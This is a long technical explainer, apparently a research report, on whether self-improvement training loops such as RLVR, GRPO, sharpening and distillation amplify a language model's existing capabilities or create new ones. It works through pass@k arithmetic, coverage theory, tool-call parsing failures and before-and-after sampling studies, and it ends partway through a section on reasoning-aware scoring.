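# Does self-improvement amplify a model's existing capabilities or create new ones, and what must the base model already be able to do?

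## Self-improvement loops, base models and tool calls

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. How it does so depends on billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. In a self-improvement loop, a model repeatedly attempts tasks, something judges the attempts, and the result changes either the weights or the material the model works with, such as notes and tools. Developers use these loops to train models for mathematics, programming and work as agents, which are systems that act over many steps through software tools.

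Researchers disagree about whether a self-improvement loop only amplifies a model's capabilities, making it reliable at tasks it already solved occasionally, or creates new ones, letting it solve tasks it did not solve before. If loops only amplify, the base model (the model the loop starts from) limits what they can achieve. Extra rounds then improve reliability only up to that limit, and a developer who wants harder problems solved needs more pretraining or a better teacher. If loops create capabilities, a modest base model with a good checker might learn to solve many of those problems. The base model probably also needs some minimum ability, since many loops cannot improve a model that never produces a correct attempt or cannot write a tool request that software can read. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute has no general answer because the effect of training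 depends on what the base model can already do on the given task.

### One round of a loop

Suppose a model is given 1,000 programming exercises, each with unit tests, which are small checks that run a finished program on known inputs. The model writes eight programs for each exercise, which differ because the software picks each token partly at random. On one exercise, two of the eight pass the tests. The update might train the model to make those two programs more probable, or save them in a file that later prompts will include. The changed system then tries the exercises again. Perhaps four programs in eight now pass, and an exercise on which every program failed in the first round may get its first success. The first round could not supply that successful program as training material, which is the main reason to run several rounds instead of a single large one.

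*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) writes the same cycle as Π′ = f(Π, τ, r), where Π is the agent system before the update and Π′ the system after it. The trajectory τ is one complete attempt, including any tool calls and their results, r is the feedback on that attempt, and f is the update procedure. The change must persist. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) similarly counts an agent as improved only if something reusable changes, so correcting a draft within one task is not enough on its own. It also lets the update procedure carry a version number, and it reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that get better at improving. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) likewise states that repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement.

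Where a self-improvement loop stores the results of each round affects how much new information can enter. When developers train the weights on the model's own successful attempts, the model writes all the training text, and only the tasks and the judgments of which attempts succeeded come from outside. The suspicion that self-improvement merely amplifies existing capabilities is strongest in this case. Training the weights on a teacher's attempts can introduce steps that the student would almost never have written, though the teacher's abilities may then limit what the student can learn. Gao and colleagues do not count standard distillation as self-evolution, because the teacher's data does not take the student's history into account.

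Improvements can also be stored in the harness, which is the set of prompts, memories, skill files and tools that shape an agent's behaviour from outside the weights. For example, a saved note can hold a fact that the model learned from an error message, and the gain disappears if someone deletes the note. In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) describe two schools that work in isolation, one rewriting the harness around fixed weights and the other training the weights inside a fixed harness. Their system does both. They claim that weight updates build an intuition for a domain that no prompt can instil, but the existence of a combined system is not enough to support that claim.

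### Four kinds of training

In pretraining, a developer trains a model on a huge body of text, adjusting its weights to give a higher probability to the token that comes next. This objective doesn't measure whether an answer is correct or helps a user. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* calls the resulting model a "base" model. This report uses that term more broadly and calls a model with no training after pretraining "pretrained-only". The content of the training text greatly affects what a model can do. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) further trained GPT models on 159 gigabytes of public Python files. The result, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written programming problems with one attempt each, while GPT-3 solved none.

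Supervised fine-tuning uses much the same arithmetic on a smaller, chosen set of examples. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Codex again on correct standalone functions, its score with one attempt rose to 37.7%. The examples can come from people, another model, or the model under training. STaR uses the model's own examples. The model writes out reasoning, a filter selects among the results, and the model trains on what remains, over several rounds. Developers also use fine-tuning as a cold start, training a model on example trajectories before reinforcement learning so that its first attempts have the right general form.

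Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example solutions. The model makes its own attempts, an automatic check marks each one, and training raises the probability of those that passed. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common version, compares each attempt's reward with the average for all attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.25. The passing attempts are 0.75 above average, so training makes them more likely, while the failures are 0.25 below and become less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the group provides no signal for updating the weights. RLVR therefore depends heavily on coverage, the probability that a model gives to correct solutions. When coverage is good, RLVR works quickly. In one of Qu's experiments with small models and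 string puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B began with 75.1% of its attempts correct and reached 98.8% after 150 updates.

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's output. In its simplest form, the student is fine-tuned on solutions the teacher writes. In another form, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. If the teacher gives 70% to one token and 20% to another, training moves the student towards that whole distribution. This gives the student guidance at every token, even on problems it has never solved, whereas a simple RLVR check returns one pass or fail for a complete attempt. The teacher can be a larger model, an earlier copy of the student, or a copy whose prompt contains the solution or some other hint. When the teacher is a copy of the student, distillation starts to resemble self-improvement.

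### A tool call from end to end

An agent's attempts consist largely of tool calls, and a model cannot run a tool itself. It can only write a request in a form that other software recognises. Hugging Face's *Tool use* gives a small example, a question about the current temperature in Paris. Before the model sees the question, the software places a schema in the prompt, which describes the available tool. In simplified form it might read:

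```
{"name": "get_current_temperature",
 "description": "Current temperature in a city",
 "parameters": {"location": "string", "unit": "celsius or fahrenheit"},
 "required": ["location", "unit"]}
```

The model's reply is a marker that opens a tool call, a piece of JSON (a standard notation for structured data) and a closing marker. The JSON in the middle is the request:

```
{"name": "get_current_temperature",
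 "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "unit": "celsius"}}
```

A parser then searches the reply for the opening marker, reads the JSON and passes the function name and arguments to the harness. The harness runs the function and adds the result, 22, to the conversation as a message from the tool. On its next turn, the model reads the conversation and answers that it is 22°C in Paris. In a long task, the model and harness repeat this exchange many times, and the model uses each result in its next request.

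Now remove one character, the last closing brace:

```
{"name": "get_current_temperature",
 "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "unit": "celsius"}
```

A person can still see what the malformed request is for, but the parser cannot load its JSON. The parser, which vLLM (a program for running language models) uses for this format, therefore reports no tool call and passes the whole reply on as ordinary text. If a complete reply contains several calls and one is broken, the parser discards them all. It accepts a call with a missing closing marker. It does not check the request against the schema, so a wrong argument name gets through and fails when the tool runs, which is often easier to recover from. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes traces in which a model supplied "date_of_birth" to a tool that required "dob", causing validation errors and further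 tries.

A model can learn to write such requests in training or be told how in the prompt. In native tool calling, developers have trained the model on a fixed format, and it receives the schema in what OpenAI's *Function calling* describes as "a syntax the model has been trained on". Developers can instead describe the format in the prompt ("reply with a JSON object that has these two fields") and rely on the model to follow instructions. Qwen's *Function Calling*, the guide to Alibaba's Qwen3 models, treats both methods as workable but warns that neither guarantees a well-formed call.

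Native formats also differ between model families. In Google's *Appel de fonction avec Gemma 4*, calls put `call:` before the function's name and use special tokens instead of quotation marks, so a parser written for the Paris example would not detect them. *K2-Horizon* reports training on nine combinations of formats for tool descriptions and tool calls to avoid dependence on one syntax.

Formatting mismatches can hide what a model is able to do. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), 64 episodes of one model ended because the parser recognised no tool call in its reply. In 60 of them, the reply was a tool call in a format the parser did not read, although the same model produced 202 replies with calls that parsed normally. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) tested models with fewer than two billion weights and found that 588 of 658 failed calls failed because the evaluator could not recover valid JSON.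 The evaluator recorded only the earliest error in each call, so some of those 588 may also have had the wrong tool or the wrong values. One model scored 100% on calculation, task creation and email but 0% on weather requests, and inspection of its outputs traced the weather failures to formatting.

Models can also fail before they produce any JSON. *ASA* (2026) describes models whose internal activity indicates that a tool is needed, but whose first few tokens commit the reply to ordinary prose. Software can remove part of the problem by blocking, at each step, every token that would break the schema. vLLM's *Tool Calling* says that a call made under this constraint will parse but may not be a good one. The model still has to choose the tool and the values. Malformed calls matter for agent training because an attempt that ends in a parsing error rarely earns a reward.

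### Counting attempts

Pass@k is the usual measure of what a model can solve. It is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct, so pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 0.02 and a pass@64 of about 0.73.

Two models with the same average benchmark score can differ greatly in how much amplification could improve them. Suppose one model solves each of ten problems 20% of the time, while another solves five of them 40% of the time and never solves the other five. Both have a pass@1 of 0.20, but with 20 attempts per problem, the first model reaches 0.99 and the second reaches only 0.50. Amplification could in principle bring the first model close to a perfect score on a single attempt, but the second would need something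 beyond amplification to solve the remaining five problems.

Because p is unknown in practice, Chen and colleagues draw n attempts, count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If two of ten attempts are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the simpler formula gives 0.67, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. Their Codex model solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100, so a single attempt missed much of what it could do.

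Pass@k has its own weaknesses. The score depends on how random the sampling is, and Chen and colleagues found that more randomness works better for larger k. When there are few possible answers, a large k also counts lucky guesses as successes, so Qu recommends reading a sample of the successful attempts to check whether the reasoning is sound.

### Three meanings of "new capability"

Much of the disagreement about self-improvement loops comes from different uses of the word "new". A capability can be called new because the base model never solved the task in k attempts, because the model has combined skills it already had in a way that no training example showed, or because it has gained a primitive skill, meaning a single step of a solution that it previously could not do even when tested on that step alone.

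Qu's string puzzles separate these meanings well. One operation rotates a five-digit string to the left, so 48215 becomes 82154. The other adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 82154 becomes 12154. Each problem requires two to four operations and uses both kinds. Qu fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, on each operation separately, never on a mixture. The model then performed both single operations without error but solved none of 150 mixed test problems, with 64 attempts at each. After RLVR, its pass@64 was 0.50 and its pass@1 was 0.476, averaged over three training runs.

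Combining the operations is a new capability if "new" means unsolved in 64 attempts. It is also new in the sense that the supervised examples never mixed the operations. The individual skills are not new, because the model could already rotate a string and change a digit. Two Qwen models with the same preparation and the same perfect scores on single operations gained nothing from RLVR, so mastering the individual operations was not enough. Models that had learned only rotation also gained nothing.

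Testing a primitive on its own can wrongly suggest that a model lacks it. Qu tested the digit change alone on models that had seen it only within 300 mixed examples. Some of them failed almost every time, but still used it correctly in some complete solutions.

Whether Gemma's gain counts as creation or amplification also depends on k. Qu checked the training logs and found that, before RLVR, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those six exactly once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 attempts. At that rate, it was more likely than not to score zero on the test set, which involved only 9,600 attempts. If the same rate applied evenly across problems, the model's pass@k at k = 64,000 would have been about 0.95 before RLVR, and the gain that looked like creation at k = 64 would count as amplification.

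## Theory: what a model can learn from its own outputs

One theoretical argument holds that self-improvement loops only amplify capabilities the model already has. In RLVR, the model generates every solution and the check only selects among them. A solution that never appears in the samples earns no reward, so training never reinforces it.

The claims about sampling and reward are mostly sound, but the conclusion is weaker than it appears. Whether a model "never" produces an answer depends on how many attempts the developer runs, and training on one problem changes how the model answers others.

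### When a group of attempts produces an update

GRPO makes the argument easy to check with arithmetic. Within a group of attempts at one problem, attempt i receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards (some versions leave out the division). Suppose all the attempts have the same reward c. Then r̄ = c, so every rᵢ − r̄ is zero and every advantage is zero too. (Software adds a tiny constant to s to avoid dividing by zero.) If the developer also penalises drift away from the starting model, that penalty still acts, but it only pulls the model back.

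If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of eight contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. That is 99% of groups when p is 1 in 2, about 7.7% when p is 1 in 100, and about 0.08%, or one group in 1,250, when p is 1 in 10,000. A single success among eight has an advantage of about 2.6, compared with 1 for each success in a group that splits four and four, so a rare success is strongly reinforced when it occurs. The main problem is the number of attempts needed to get one. Larger groups don't reduce that number, since a group of 64 is about eight times as likely to contain the rare success but takes eight times as many attempts.

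A finer reward can help a model start improving sooner. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) contrasts outcome rewards, which are zero at every token before the last, with rewards that score each step of the reasoning. Partial credit for a final answer has a similar effect. If a program receives 0.3 for passing three of ten tests, wrong programs can receive different rewards, and the model can learn from them before it has solved any problem. Partial credit helps only when it leads the model towards a full solution.

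### Sharpening: improvement with no outside check

The case for amplification is strongest when nothing outside the model judges its attempts. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) start from the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory which implies that a model cannot gain new information by training on its own output. They suggest that such training can still help by making "hidden knowledge" easier to reach.

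Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, can miss a model's most probable reply. Suppose a model begins its reply with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, ten continuations are equally likely. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90% and a single alternative has the other 10%. The most probable complete reply begins with B and has a probability of 36%, while each reply beginning with A has only 6%. Greedy decoding misses the most probable reply because it starts with A. Finding the most probable reply can be very hard in general, but computing the probability of a given reply is easy.

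Huang and colleagues use the term sharpening for training that moves a model towards the replies it rates highest. In their main analysis, the rating is the reply's log-probability under the base model. One method samples N replies to each prompt, keeps the most probable and fine-tunes on it. Another uses reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. Ideally, this makes each reply's probability proportional to its base-model probability raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 1, this squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one, which raises the B reply from 36% to about 78%.

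The number of samples needed depends on how often the base model produces its own best reply. Huang and colleagues define a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of one divided by that reply's probability. They prove that if a method can only sample from the base model and see each sample's probability, the number of samples it needs in the worst case is at least proportional to this coefficient. If the best reply has a probability of 1 in 10,000, that means on the order of 10,000 samples. They also give a method that avoids this requirement by exploring deliberately, but it needs a clear margin between the best reply and the runner-up and a family of models with a simple enough structure.

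Huang and colleagues also tested sharpening on real models. Choosing the most probable of 50 replies beat ordinary sampling for every pairing of model and task, though it did not always beat greedy decoding. After fine-tuning on its own choices, Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, improved on greedy decoding by 19% on MATH (competition problems) but by only 2% on GSM8K (school word problems). These figures probably overstate the gains a little, since they come from the best checkpoint of each run.

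The theory of sharpening assumes that a model's most probable replies are good ones. With an older OpenAI model on GSM8K, choosing the most probable reply from a larger set of samples lowered accuracy, because those replies were short and skipped the reasoning. Sharpening is amplification almost by definition, since it aims for the reply that is already most probable under the base model. The theory has little bearing on loops with an independent checker.

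### The generation-verification gap

A model can also judge its attempts by reading them and giving them a score. Whether this helps depends on how well it judges. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the attempts the model keeps − accuracy of all its attempts

Suppose 40 of a model's 100 attempts are correct, and it keeps 50 of them, including 30 correct ones. Accuracy is 40% across all attempts and 60% among those kept, so the gap is 20 points. One round of training on the kept attempts should then improve the model's accuracy by about that much, less whatever the update fails to reproduce. Song and colleagues give three conditions for improvement: the attempts must vary in quality, the model's scores must help identify the better ones, and the update must faithfully reproduce the kept attempts.

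The second condition sets a minimum capability that does not depend on coverage. On GSM8K, Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Llama-2 7B showed no positive gap under nearly all the scoring methods, although both solved some problems. On 4-by-4 sudoku, Qwen-2 72B solved only 8.8% of puzzles, but filtering its own attempts added 17 points, while the three smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing. Checking a sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, but it still requires some reasoning. On trivia questions, by contrast, Qwen-2 72B answered 41% correctly but its gap was below one point, presumably because a model that lacks a fact also cannot recognise it.

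When the same model generated and judged the outputs, the gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds, for models from 7 billion to 72 billion weights. Song and colleagues expected such a limit because no new information enters the loop. The 7B and 14B models improved more in the first round than the gap could explain. The extra improvement came from following the required answer format more closely, which might have been mistaken for better reasoning in a less careful experiment.

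An outside checker removes the need for the model to judge its own work. A weak model with reliable unit tests can select correct programs that it could not have recognised itself, but only if it writes some.

### What coverage costs

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) analyses loops with an outside reward. Its coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which the ideal trained model is more likely than the base model to give any one response. If the ideal model almost always writes a response that the base model writes once in 10,000 attempts, the coefficient is about 10,000.

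Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm that can only sample from the model generally needs at least about that many samples, unless it checks the reward of a sizeable fraction of all possible responses. In their proof, there is one hidden good response. The algorithm can find it either by drawing from the base model until it appears or by searching through possible settings of the weights, which takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of features. They also give an algorithm that still has to draw the samples, but whose number of reward checks does not depend on coverage. This matters if each check is a slow experiment or a human judgment.

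Under this theorem, a model can still reach rare solutions, but doing so takes a lot of computation. The theorem uses a simplified model in which training adjusts a linear combination of fixed features, roughly like training only the last layer of a network.

The penalty for drift imposes something closer to a hard limit. In this framework, the ideal trained model can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of exp(R/β), where R is the range of the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so a solution that starts at 1 in a billion can reach only about 1 in 45,000. The developer can raise this limit by weakening the penalty. The developer can also reset the reference point to the current model from time to time, after which the factor applies again, starting from the current model's probabilities.

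Exploring one step at a time can take far less computation than sampling whole attempts. Suppose a solution requires 30 choices and the base model makes each correctly half the time. A complete correct attempt then appears about once in a billion samples. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that can return to a partial solution and sample the next step from there. They show that the computation it needs depends on the step-by-step ratio, which is only 2 here, and grows polynomially with the solution's length. They regard this as a proof of concept, and it requires an extra assumption about how the ideal model can be written step by step. Standard GRPO samples whole attempts, so it does not get this benefit. When it fails on a long task, the base model may still have good coverage of every step, even if it has poor coverage of complete solutions.

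A model that has only been pretrained gets its coverage from the training text. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) define a coverage profile for a budget of N samples. It is the share of responses, drawn from the training data's distribution, to which the model gives at most 1/N of the probability that the distribution gives them, so a smaller share means better coverage. They prove that a small share is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed, where the model writes N attempts and a reward picks the best. They say the role of coverage for GRPO is "less well understood".

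Their main result is that ordinary next-token training improves coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy, the usual measure of pretraining progress. Cross-entropy over a whole response tends to grow with the response's length, and a few responses to which the model assigns far too little probability can dominate it. Coverage counts each of these responses once, no matter how far off the probability is. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse during training while a measure closely related to cross-entropy kept improving. The model with the lowest pretraining loss is therefore not always the best starting point for a self-improvement loop.

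*The Coverage Principle* assumes that the training data contains correct responses to the task reasonably often, and that the model is flexible enough to represent the data. It explains how a model inherits coverage from that data, but gives no reason to expect coverage of a task for which the data contains no correct responses.

### Support and the sampling budget

The strictest version of the amplification argument concerns a model's support, the set of responses to which it gives nonzero probability. If a base model gave a solution zero probability, sampling would never produce it. In the ideal result of reward training with a drift penalty, each response's probability is its base probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward, so a probability of zero would stay zero.

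Real models do not satisfy the condition. A language model turns its scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero and therefore does the same for every finite response. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, accept this point and define support by budget instead. A question is in a model's empirical support if at least one of n sampled responses passes the check. The chance of that is the question's pass@n, so questions with success rates far below 1/n rarely appear. (Some sampling software also cuts off improbable tokens, which can bring real zeros back. Wu and colleagues therefore hold the sampling settings fixed when they compare models.)

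Even a large number of failed attempts can't rule out a small chance of success. If a model fails 8,192 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700, at the 95% confidence level. That rate would be ample for a long training run, because about one in every 340 groups of eight attempts would include a success and so provide a training signal.

The rest of the support argument is an empirical claim about current training recipes. Wu and colleagues compared the questions that models could solve before and after RLVR, and found that more questions left the empirical support than entered it. One small model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, gained 48 questions and lost 175. The amplification argument predicts that RLVR adds nothing to the support, but it doesn't explain why RLVR would remove anything.

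### What the amplification argument leaves out

Training can raise the probability of a solution the model has never sampled, even though that solution has received no reward. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so reinforcing a technique on one problem may make it more likely on another.

Suppose a hard problem requires three techniques, and the model uses each of them 5% of the time, independently. It solves the problem once in 8,000 attempts, so about 999 in 1,000 groups of eight attempts provide no training signal. Suppose the training set also includes easier problems that each need only one of the techniques. The model solves these 5% of the time, so about a third of the groups provide a signal. If training on them raises the use of each technique to 50%, and this increase carries over to the hard problem, the model will solve that problem once in eight attempts and can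 then train on it directly. With k = 64, the hard problem counts as capability creation, even though every step followed the rules of RLVR.

Each update changes the distribution that the next round samples from, but the first update needs some signal to learn from. If a model trains on only one hard problem, with a pass-or-fail reward, and never succeeds, its distribution stays the same in every round. Problems of varying difficulty, partial credit or an example from another source can provide the missing signal.

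Song and colleagues considered whether mastering simple tasks would help with harder ones, but in their experiments they saw extra gains only from formatting. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that combining partly reliable skills might explain some of the questions that ProRL gained.

A checker that only selects among a model's attempts can still provide new information. When one attempt in 10,000 passes, learning which one gives the model roughly 13 bits of information it did not have. The average is much lower, about 0.0015 bits per attempt, because nearly all the verdicts are failures that the model could have predicted. When half the attempts pass, the average is one bit. This gain is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the information comes from the test suite or proof checker. Foster and colleagues describe repeatedly submitting proposals to a formal proof checker as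 a possible route to abilities beyond those of people.

An agent's attempts also include text from outside the model, such as search results and error messages, that the model might never have produced itself. Developers often exclude this text from the training target, but the model's next actions depend on it. For example, an agent might succeed at using an unfamiliar tool after reading its manual, when it might not have managed without the manual. Training on that attempt teaches the model to make good use of the manual, and may or may not teach it the manual's contents.

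### Which combinations can RLVR learn?

The three-technique example assumed that training would reinforce the right techniques. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, prove when this assumption holds. In their setup, a solution is a chain of S steps, and at each step the language model chooses from a fixed set of operations, all of which it can already perform perfectly. Training changes only which operation it picks, and the checker checks only the final answer. The theorem therefore covers learning new combinations of primitive skills, but not acquiring a new primitive skill.

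Everything depends on what Barzilai and colleagues call the task-advantage ratio:

ρ = P(pass, if the model picks this operation at this step) / P(pass, if it picks another)

Training on passing attempts provably makes an operation more likely, on average, when its ratio ρ is above 1 and less likely when ρ is below 1. Suppose the correct operation has ρ of at least 1 + α at every step, every wrong operation has ρ below 1, and both remain true as the model improves. Then RLVR learns the correct chain in a number of updates that grows roughly with S²(1 + 1/α). It takes longer if the base model seldom picks the correct operations.

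Some problems meet this condition easily. If each wrong step leaves a chance λ of still reaching an acceptable answer, then α is at least (1 − λ)/λ. With λ = 0.5, this gives α = 1, however long the chain. Parity problems are at the other extreme. The model reads a string of d bits, decides whether to include each one, and reports whether the included bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The checker compares this answer with the correct one for a secret subset of the bits. Any wrong subset gives the right answer half the time, so choosing correctly for one bit helps only if all the other choices are right too. For a model that starts by guessing, α is 1/2ᵈ⁻¹, or about 1 in 524,000 for 20 bits. The model can already include and ignore bits, and many of its attempts pass, but those attempts contain almost no information about which choices were correct.

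The theorem counts updates but not the attempts needed to find passing examples, and it can take many attempts to find one. For a chain of 40 steps with λ = 0.5 and a base model that picks correctly half the time, a fully correct chain appears about once in a trillion attempts. The checker also accepts some flawed chains, so about 1 attempt in 100,000 passes, but that still requires a lot of sampling at the start of training.

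The quality of the base model can also determine which solution training settles on. In another example from Barzilai and colleagues, the prompt is the digit 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. Writing 1 and 1 always passes, writing 2 and 2 passes only when the prompt is 1, and mixed answers fail. Let p be the probability that the model writes 1 at each step. If it starts with 1, the correct digit, it passes with probability p. If it starts with 2, it passes with probability (1 − p)/2. The ratio of the first pass rate to the second is 2p/(1 − p), which is above 1 only if p is above 1/3. A base model above that threshold learns to write 1 and 1, while one below it learns to write 2 and 2, which passes half the time.

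At p = 0.2, the base model writes the correct pair for prompt 2 in 4% of attempts and would find it within 64 attempts 93% of the time, so coverage is not the obstacle. RLVR then raises the average success rate from 36% to 50% but lowers the success rate on prompt 2 from 4% to zero. Wu and colleagues counted losses of this kind, where training improves the average but the model stops solving a problem that the base model could sometimes solve.

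The threshold arises because the calculation pools passing attempts from both prompts, and more of them come from the easier prompt. Elsewhere in their set-up, Barzilai and colleagues describe drawing attempts on each prompt until one passes. Taken literally, that rule would remove the threshold. Half of the training examples would then come from prompt 2, where only the correct pair passes, so the model would move towards the correct answer from any starting point above zero. Spending more attempts on the problems a model usually fails can therefore change what it learns, as well as how fast.

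## Repeated-sampling tests before and after training

Researchers can look for new capabilities by having a model attempt the same problems hundreds of times each, before and after training, and comparing which problems each version solves at least once. If reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only amplifies existing capabilities, the trained model should lead at one attempt, but the base model should catch up as the number of attempts grows. If RLVR creates new capabilities, some of that lead should remain even after many attempts.

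### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on a wide range of models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, and much of the current dispute is about how to interpret their results. For mathematics, they compared pretrained-only models, mainly Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion weights) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion), with versions that other researchers had trained with RLVR. They gave each model 128 attempts per problem on the larger benchmarks and up to 1,024 on small ones such as AIME24, which has 30 problems from a 2024 American competition. They ran similar tests on programming and on maths problems with pictures, starting from models that already had some fine-tuning.

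The trained models led at one attempt, and the base models usually overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics questions, the 32-billion-weight base model was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
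|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 rose mostly in the first 150 training steps, while pass@256 fell mostly after that. By step 450, pass@1 had risen less than a third of the way from its starting value to the base model's pass@256. So if RLVR only amplifies existing capabilities, most of the possible amplification had not happened by the end of this run.

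The base model did not always lead at large k. Yue and colleagues compared six RLVR algorithms on the same test problems, and models trained with three of them matched or slightly exceeded the base model at 256 attempts, scoring 69.2%, 69.2% and 69.7%.

Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME24, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 problems and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a published excerpt from a programming benchmark, the trained model failed four problems that the base model solved, and solved one that the base model did not. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model can also solve whatever the trained model solves. That one programming problem is an exception at the number of attempts they used, and the trained model is very unlikely to have passed a full set of unit tests by luck.

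They also measured how probable the trained model's solutions to two AIME24 problems were under the base model. These solutions were about as probable as the base model's own more typical ones. This fits the amplification account, though two problems are a very small sample.

Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Its pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's at every k. A model of this size could therefore learn to solve more problems, which Yue and colleagues attribute to reasoning patterns learned from DeepSeek-R1. However, the training problems and the amount of training differed along with the method.

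Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 103,000 maths problems in two separate runs, one using supervised fine-tuning and the other using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt per problem (40.8% against 36.0%), but supervised training scored higher with 256 (66.9% against 55.2%, with the base model at 63.2%). Across six benchmarks, supervised training never reduced the number of problems solved in 256 attempts, while DAPO reduced it on four. The supervised run also had worked solutions to imitate, so it received more information than the DAPO run.

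### Why training loses problems

A fall in total pass@k can hide gains on some problems, because losses on others outweigh them. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that most ordinary RLVR training goes to problems where it cannot raise pass@256. If a model solves a problem in one of every eight attempts, the chance that it fails all 256 is about 1 in 10¹⁵. Further training on that problem can improve pass@1, but it also concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often, which can make rare solutions to other problems even rarer.

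In their own run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th pass through the training set, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have avoided most of that loss and given up almost no pass@1 accuracy.

Yuan and colleagues also followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Some such gains would appear even without training, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and then a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256.

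In a more direct experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained the model only on problems where all eight of its current attempts had failed. GRPO gets no signal from such a group because it subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves zero when every attempt has the same reward. Yuan and colleagues instead gave each failure a reward of −1 and did not subtract the average. Each update therefore made the sampled wrong attempts less likely and left more probability for other outputs, including correct solutions the model had never sampled. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, which would not be expected if training only reinforced successful samples.

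The gains were modest, though. A refined version of the method solved 19 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 16 for the base model and 14 for GRPO. On three larger benchmarks, it scored within half a point of the base model. These results are stronger evidence that developers can avoid the losses than that RLVR lets models solve many new problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) takes the stricter view that ordinary RLVR can only "exploit, preserve, or collapse" what the base model's distribution contains.

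### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random each time would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. A base model's success at large k could therefore include many correct answers that it reached by chance, although language models do not guess uniformly.

Yue and colleagues knew of this risk, so they read the successful solutions to the hardest problems, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had 25 such problems on GSM8K, and 24 of them had at least one sound solution. On AIME24, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, five of six had one, and a seventh was too ambiguous to classify. This is good evidence that the base model's successes were not all luck, but the AIME24 check covers very few problems.

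Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, score the reasoning along with the answer. If a model makes G attempts at a problem, and D of them have both a correct answer and sound reasoning, then

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G−D, K)/C(G, K)

CoT-Pass@k uses the usual Pass@k estimator but counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning, are correct. If 8 of 1,024 attempts have the right answer but only 2 of those also have sound reasoning, Pass@128 is about 0.66 and CoT-Pass@128 is about 0.23.

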